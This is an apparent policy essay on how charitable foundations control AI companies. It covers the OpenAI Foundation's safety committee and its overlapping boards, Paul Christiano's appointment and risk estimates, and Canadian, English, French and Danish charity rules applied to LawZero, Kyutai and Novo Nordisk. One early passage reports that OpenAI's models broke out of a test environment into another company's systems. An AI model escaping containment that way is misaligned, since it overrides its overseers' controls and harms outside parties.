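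The group's strongest criticism concerned staffing. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee's part-time directors oversee the company. Most of the Foundation's new hires worked on grants or general operations. Taylor's testimony supported this concern. Asked whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A separate research team would not necessarily improve oversight, but a few part-time directors can hardly check thousands of people's work without expert help. The Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, so it could easily afford to hire its own experts instead of borrowing company employees, who would be reviewing their colleagues' decisions.

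In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. It then said the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known of earlier warnings.

The group also criticised the overlap between the boards. Directors who serve on both have to switch between two sets of duties, sometimes over the same question. If most of them are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors means little, because these shared directors would be dismissing themselves. The agreement's remedy is annual training by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

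OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to keep its mission and its commercial success advancing together. The argument has some merit, since two entirely separate boards might give the company contradictory instructions, and directors who know the business are harder to mislead. It is weakest for safety decisions, because the agreement requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests in those decisions, and people with no duties to shareholders would find that easier. In October 2025 OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

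### The second separate director

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board as the second separate director on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the safety committee and attends meetings of the company's board as a nonvoting observer.

The wording of the California agreement leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano's appointment satisfied it. Under the agreement, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair will serve only on the charity's board. OpenAI had likewise said that a second Foundation director would move to serving only there. Christiano was new, so if "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI did not do exactly what it had promised. Delaware's summary requires only two directors who are not on the company's board, which OpenAI now has. *OpenAI Report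 Card*, otherwise very critical, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

Moving an existing director would have made little difference to the overlap:

| Foundation board | Directors | Also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Before the July 2026 appointments | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| After Vélez and Vince joined | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| After Christiano joined | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| If an existing director had left the company's board instead | 10 | 8 (80%) |

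Christiano, the newcomer, probably did more for oversight because he gave the committee a specialist. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He has ties to both the company and the small circle around Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. Because of his role at OpenAI's charity, he will step aside there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government will lose some of his expertise.

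Christiano seems independent in the sense that he is willing to disagree with OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He estimated a 4 percent risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15 percent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

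Even so, Christiano and Kolter have only two of the Foundation's 11 votes. To win a majority for replacing the company's leadership, they would need the votes of four directors who also sit on the company's board. They have more influence on the safety committee. D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone served on it with Kolter in 2024, and if all three are still members, Christiano and Kolter need only one of their votes to stop a release.

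Christiano asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could start by publishing the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the contract that gives the committee a right of approval.

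## How Canada, Britain, France and Denmark draw the line

Other countries also give charities tax relief and try to stop donors from abusing it, but often without counting donors. Canada looks mainly at who controls a charity, England and Wales rely on the duties of its trustees, and Denmark lets a foundation control a large company permanently.

### Canada's control test

Canada sorts registered charities into three classes. Charitable organisations mainly do their own work, public foundations mainly fund others, and private foundations may do either. Under the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act*, a charity must meet two conditions to stay out of the private class:

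- More than half of its directors are at arm's length from each other, from the rest of the board and from any donor who has contributed more than half of its capital.
- No such majority donor controls it, directly or indirectly.

Two people are at arm's length if they are unrelated and act independently. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Excess Corporate Holdings Regime for Private Foundations*, close business ties alone can mean that they are not independent. A charity with only one director is automatically a private foundation, as the agency's *Types of registered charities (designations)* explains.

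Canada's rules were once closer to the American approach, because a charity with a majority donor could be a private foundation even if that donor didn't control it. In 2005 the government proposed using the control test instead. The Philanthropist's *A Comparison of the Three Categories of Registered Charities* (2005) warned that some charities might no longer fit their existing class.

The same laboratory can get opposite results under the American and Canadian tests. The table assumes that private donors give all the money directly, that the laboratory is past its American grace period, and that most of its directors are at arm's length.

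| Laboratory's donors | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| One gives 70 percent but has no control, and three give 10 percent each | Private foundation (8% public support) | Charitable organisation |
| One gives 68 percent and controls the board, and sixteen give 2 percent each | Public charity (34%) | Private foundation |
| Three give a third each, and none has control | Private foundation (6%) | Charitable organisation |

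For a safety mission, Canada's rule gives the right result in the second case and the US rule does not. But control is harder to measure than a donor's share of funding. A donor who supplies 70 percent of a laboratory's money can influence it by threatening to stop giving, and officials would have to decide whether that amounts to control. The Canadian test also does not cover a founder who dominates a laboratory but has given it little money.

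A donor counts as a majority donor only if their share of the laboratory's capital exceeds half both now and immediately after their last gift. For example, if a donor gives C$10 million to a laboratory, bringing its capital to C$30 million, and the laboratory later spends that down to C$8 million, the gift is larger than the remaining capital. The donor is still not a majority donor, because the gift was only a third of the capital when the laboratory received it.

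### What Canadian charities may sell and own

A Canadian private foundation may not carry on any business, even one related to its purpose. Managing its own investments generally does not count as a business, according to the Government of Canada's *Private foundations and investment portfolios*. A charitable organisation or public foundation may run a related business. A laboratory might therefore be able to sell access to a safety tool as a charitable organisation, but not as a private foundation.

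Canada introduced its limit on private foundations' shareholdings in 2007, almost four decades after the United States. Like the American limit, it is generally 20 percent and includes insiders' holdings. But Canada applies it to each class of shares instead of to votes, so a foundation cannot avoid it by exchanging its shares for nonvoting ones.

Suppose a founder who controls a private foundation gives it 30 percent of an AI company's only class of shares and keeps 10 percent. The foundation has to sell 20 points, as it would in the United States, but it has much less time. An American foundation gets five years. The Canada Revenue Agency sets these deadlines:

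| How the foundation got the excess shares | Deadline for selling them |
|---|---|
| Bought them | End of the same financial year |
| Gift from someone who controls the foundation | End of the next year |
| Gift from an unrelated donor | End of the second year after |
| Bequest | End of the fifth year after |

The government can revoke the registration of a foundation that misses its deadline. It also publishes a foundation's holdings above 2 percent of a class of shares, along with the combined holdings of its insiders, so the public can see how much of a company a donor and a foundation control together.

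The 20 percent limit does not apply to public foundations, but they may not acquire control of a company. A gift of shares does not break this rule, because the law counts only shares that the foundation has bought or otherwise paid for. A donor who does not control a public foundation could therefore give it an entire AI company. The law does not ban charitable organisations from acquiring control of a company.

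Canada's payout rule covers all three classes of charity. Each year a charity must spend 3.5 percent of the first C$1 million of property that it does not use directly for charitable work or administration, and 5 percent of the rest. Small holdings are exempt. As an American public charity, the OpenAI Foundation has no payout duty, but a Canadian charity with a $130 billion stake would have to spend about $6.5 billion a year unless it could show that it used the stake directly in its charitable work. This duty would apply without the charity becoming a private foundation, so the payout would not threaten its control of the company.

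Canadian private foundations also have more political freedom than American ones. The Government of Canada treats work on public policy as charitable if it supports a charity's stated purposes and the charity does not support or oppose a party or candidate. A Canadian private foundation devoted to reducing the dangers of AI could campaign for a safety bill, but doing so would expose an American foundation to a penalty tax.

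Canada limits how much registered journalism organisations can depend on one donor, to protect their independence. Such an organisation generally may not get more than 20 percent of its yearly revenue in gifts from one source, although bequests and gifts in its first year are exempt. It must also publicly name anyone who gives more than C$5,000 in a year. A group that evaluates AI models has much the same need for independence as a newspaper, and a similar rule would suit it better than either country's general test, although few such groups could meet the 20 percent limit today.

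### LawZero's governments and donors

In Canada, the rules for funding an AI laboratory depend heavily on whether it is a registered charity, which it does not have to advertise. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, is building "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could monitor other AI systems. LawZero calls itself a nonprofit, but it is unclear whether it is a registered charity. The Council on Foundations' *Nonprofit Law in Canada* (2026) treats nonprofit organisations and charities as separate categories, although neither may distribute income to its members. If LawZero is not registered, a Canadian charity can still fund it, but must ensure that the money goes only to charitable work and keep records to prove it.

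LawZero's first donors would have made it hard for the organization to pass the American public support test. Waters (2025) reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that it had raised nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. If those four had given all of the money and the 2 percent cap had applied to each, 8 percent would have counted as public support. Fortune (2026) also lists the Gates Foundation as a backer.

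In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to be LawZero's "meaningful backer" and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany announced joint funding, which LawZero (2026) put at up to C$300 million. The money will pay for research, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada.

If the governments pay the full amount within five years, LawZero would easily pass the American test. Its first $30 million is worth roughly C$41 million, so even if none of that counted, public support would be about 88 percent, leaving aside the Gates grant. But LawZero would depend on two governments for most of its money, although it chose to be a nonprofit partly to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and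 Germany* (Riehl, 2026). The American test would count the government money as broad public support, even though either government could threaten LawZero's plans by withdrawing.

Canada's control test has a similar gap. It exempts the federal and provincial governments, so a charity can avoid being classed as a private foundation even if the federal government controls it and supplies most of its money. Revenu Québec's *Public foundation* describes the same exemption for Quebec's taxes. Neither exemption covers foreign governments, so Germany could make LawZero a private foundation if LawZero were a registered charity, but only if Germany provided more than half of the capital and either controlled the laboratory or was not at arm's length from at least half of the directors. An ordinary grant would not raise the question of control, but a grant agreement that let Germany approve the research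 programme might.

LawZero's board would probably pass the test, which requires more than half of the directors to be at arm's length. In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named six directors: Bengio, the former Nike executive Maria Eitel as chair, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief John Rose and Valérie Pisano. Pisano runs Mila, the institute that Bengio founded and that incubated LawZero. Even if Pisano and Bengio are not at arm's length, the other four directors make up two thirds of the board. The board would fail if one of those four were also not at arm's length, because three out of six is not more than half.

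If LawZero registered as a charitable organisation, it might be able to charge AI companies for monitoring their models. As a private foundation, it could not charge them and would have to rely on its backers for longer.

### Trustees in England and Wales

Charity law in England and Wales has no public support test and does not put foundations with one donor in a stricter class, so a single person can fund a charitable AI laboratory indefinitely. The charity must have only charitable purposes and benefit the public, and any private benefit must be incidental. Its trustees must act in the charity's interests and manage conflicts of interest. Without specific authority, they generally may not take a salary from the charity or sell things to it.

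These duties bind a founder who becomes a trustee, but not a donor who stays off the board. They also allow a charity to own a whole company. When the drug maker Henry Wellcome died in 1936, a charitable trust inherited all the shares in his business. It kept every share until the company was listed on the stock market in 1986, and sold its remaining stake to Glaxo in 1995. Under present American rules, a foundation that inherited such a company would normally have to start selling within a few years. The Wellcome Trust could choose when to sell, and it now funds medical research from diversified investments.

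That freedom would help an AI developer only if the trustees were willing to use it. Trustees must consider whether to diversify, so they would need a good reason to keep most of a charity's wealth in one risky business. Preventing the release of a dangerous model could be one, if safety were part of the charity's purpose.

### Kyutai and its three founders

Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that publishes open AI research, started in November 2023 with six researchers and three founding donors. According to Kyutai (2023), the telecoms group Iliad and the shipping group CMA CGM gave €100 million each. Xavier Niel controls Iliad, and Rodolphe Saadé runs CMA CGM. The third donor was Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Patel (2023) described its contribution as undisclosed. The total was nearly €300 million.

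Kyutai's founders called it "a private, non-profit initiative". Several French legal forms fit this description, including an association, an endowment fund and a foundation, and it is unclear which one Kyutai uses.

In the United States, a laboratory like Kyutai, with three private donors, would have public support of 6 percent. It could use the five-year grace period but would then become a private foundation unless it raised more money from other sources. Two new donors giving about €6.3 million each would bring it to 10 percent, enough to let it try to persuade the IRS that it was publicly supported. To pass the one-third test, it would need fourteen new donors giving about €8.3 million each, or €117 million in all.

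Private foundation status might not affect the research much, since a laboratory that spends its money on its own work could probably qualify as an operating foundation. Obtaining computing power would be more awkward because Iliad owns the cloud company Scaleway. Under the self-dealing rule, Scaleway could donate computing power to an American version of Kyutai, but it would owe tax if it sold any, even at cost.

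In Canada, the same laboratory would probably be a charitable organisation, because none of its three equal donors has given more than half. Neither system would stop the founders from agreeing informally on what the laboratory should study. Kyutai (2023) describes its mission as AI research that benefits everyone "via open science", and this openness offers some protection because outsiders can at least examine the results.

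### How a Danish foundation keeps control

Danish law goes furthest in allowing a foundation to control a company. A founder can transfer a controlling stake to a foundation, which has no owners, and cannot later take the shares back. The foundation's charter can require its board to keep control of the company. The Danish Business Authority supervises such foundations, so the board must answer to a regulator.

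The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with only about 28 percent of the capital, because the company has two classes of shares. The foundation's holding company owns all the A shares, which have ten times as many votes for their size as the B shares that investors trade. The A shares are about 24 percent of the capital:

```
votes from A shares = (10 x 24) / (10 x 24 + 76) = 76%
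```

The foundation also owns some B shares, giving it about 77 percent of the votes in total. An American private foundation would have to give up most of those votes.

The company could raise a great deal of capital without ending this control. If it doubled its share count by issuing only B shares, the A shares would fall to 12 percent of the capital but keep 58 percent of the votes. They would lose their majority of the votes only if they fell below about 9 percent of the capital. The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock is even better protected, since new ordinary shares do not dilute its power to appoint directors.

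Critics cited by The Chronicle of Philanthropy contrast OpenAI's overlapping boards with Novo's "fully independent board" and its large, predictable grants. They are right about the grants but overstate the difference in independence. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced they would leave after a dispute with the foundation over the board. The following month, shareholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company too.

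### Whether foundation ownership works

The best evidence on foundation ownership comes largely from Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his co-authors. In 2018 Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote a figure from the Danish research that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others.

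That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders are more likely to leave a successful company to a foundation than a failing one. A thriving company can also disappear from the records when a rival buys it, and foundations seldom sell. If half of all ordinary companies ended in takeovers, counting those as survivors would close the gap.

The results on profit are less dramatic. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did at least as well as other listed companies. This is still surprising, because a foundation's directors do not personally profit when the company does. The finding suggests that American lawmakers need not assume foundation ownership will hurt a business.

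Henry Hansmann of Yale and Thomsen then compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with each other, using data from 2003 to 2008. Companies tended to do better when the foundation was more distant from the business, for instance when different people sat on the two boards. Successful companies may be better able to afford separate boards, so the link may not be causal. The finding is still some evidence against OpenAI's argument that overlapping boards help the mission and the business advance together.

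This research applies only loosely to a fast-growing AI company, because most foundation-owned companies became established before they needed outside capital on anything like the scale of AI. Investors buy shares with few votes in technology companies such as Meta, so weak voting rights alone would not make fundraising impossible. But those investors expect the founder to want a higher share price, and they might pay less if a foundation could halt the company's best product for safety reasons.

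The studies also measure survival and profit, and an AI company could do well on both while releasing dangerous models. The Novo dispute is a warning because the foundation used its control to make the company compete harder. It wanted faster change after the company lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs.
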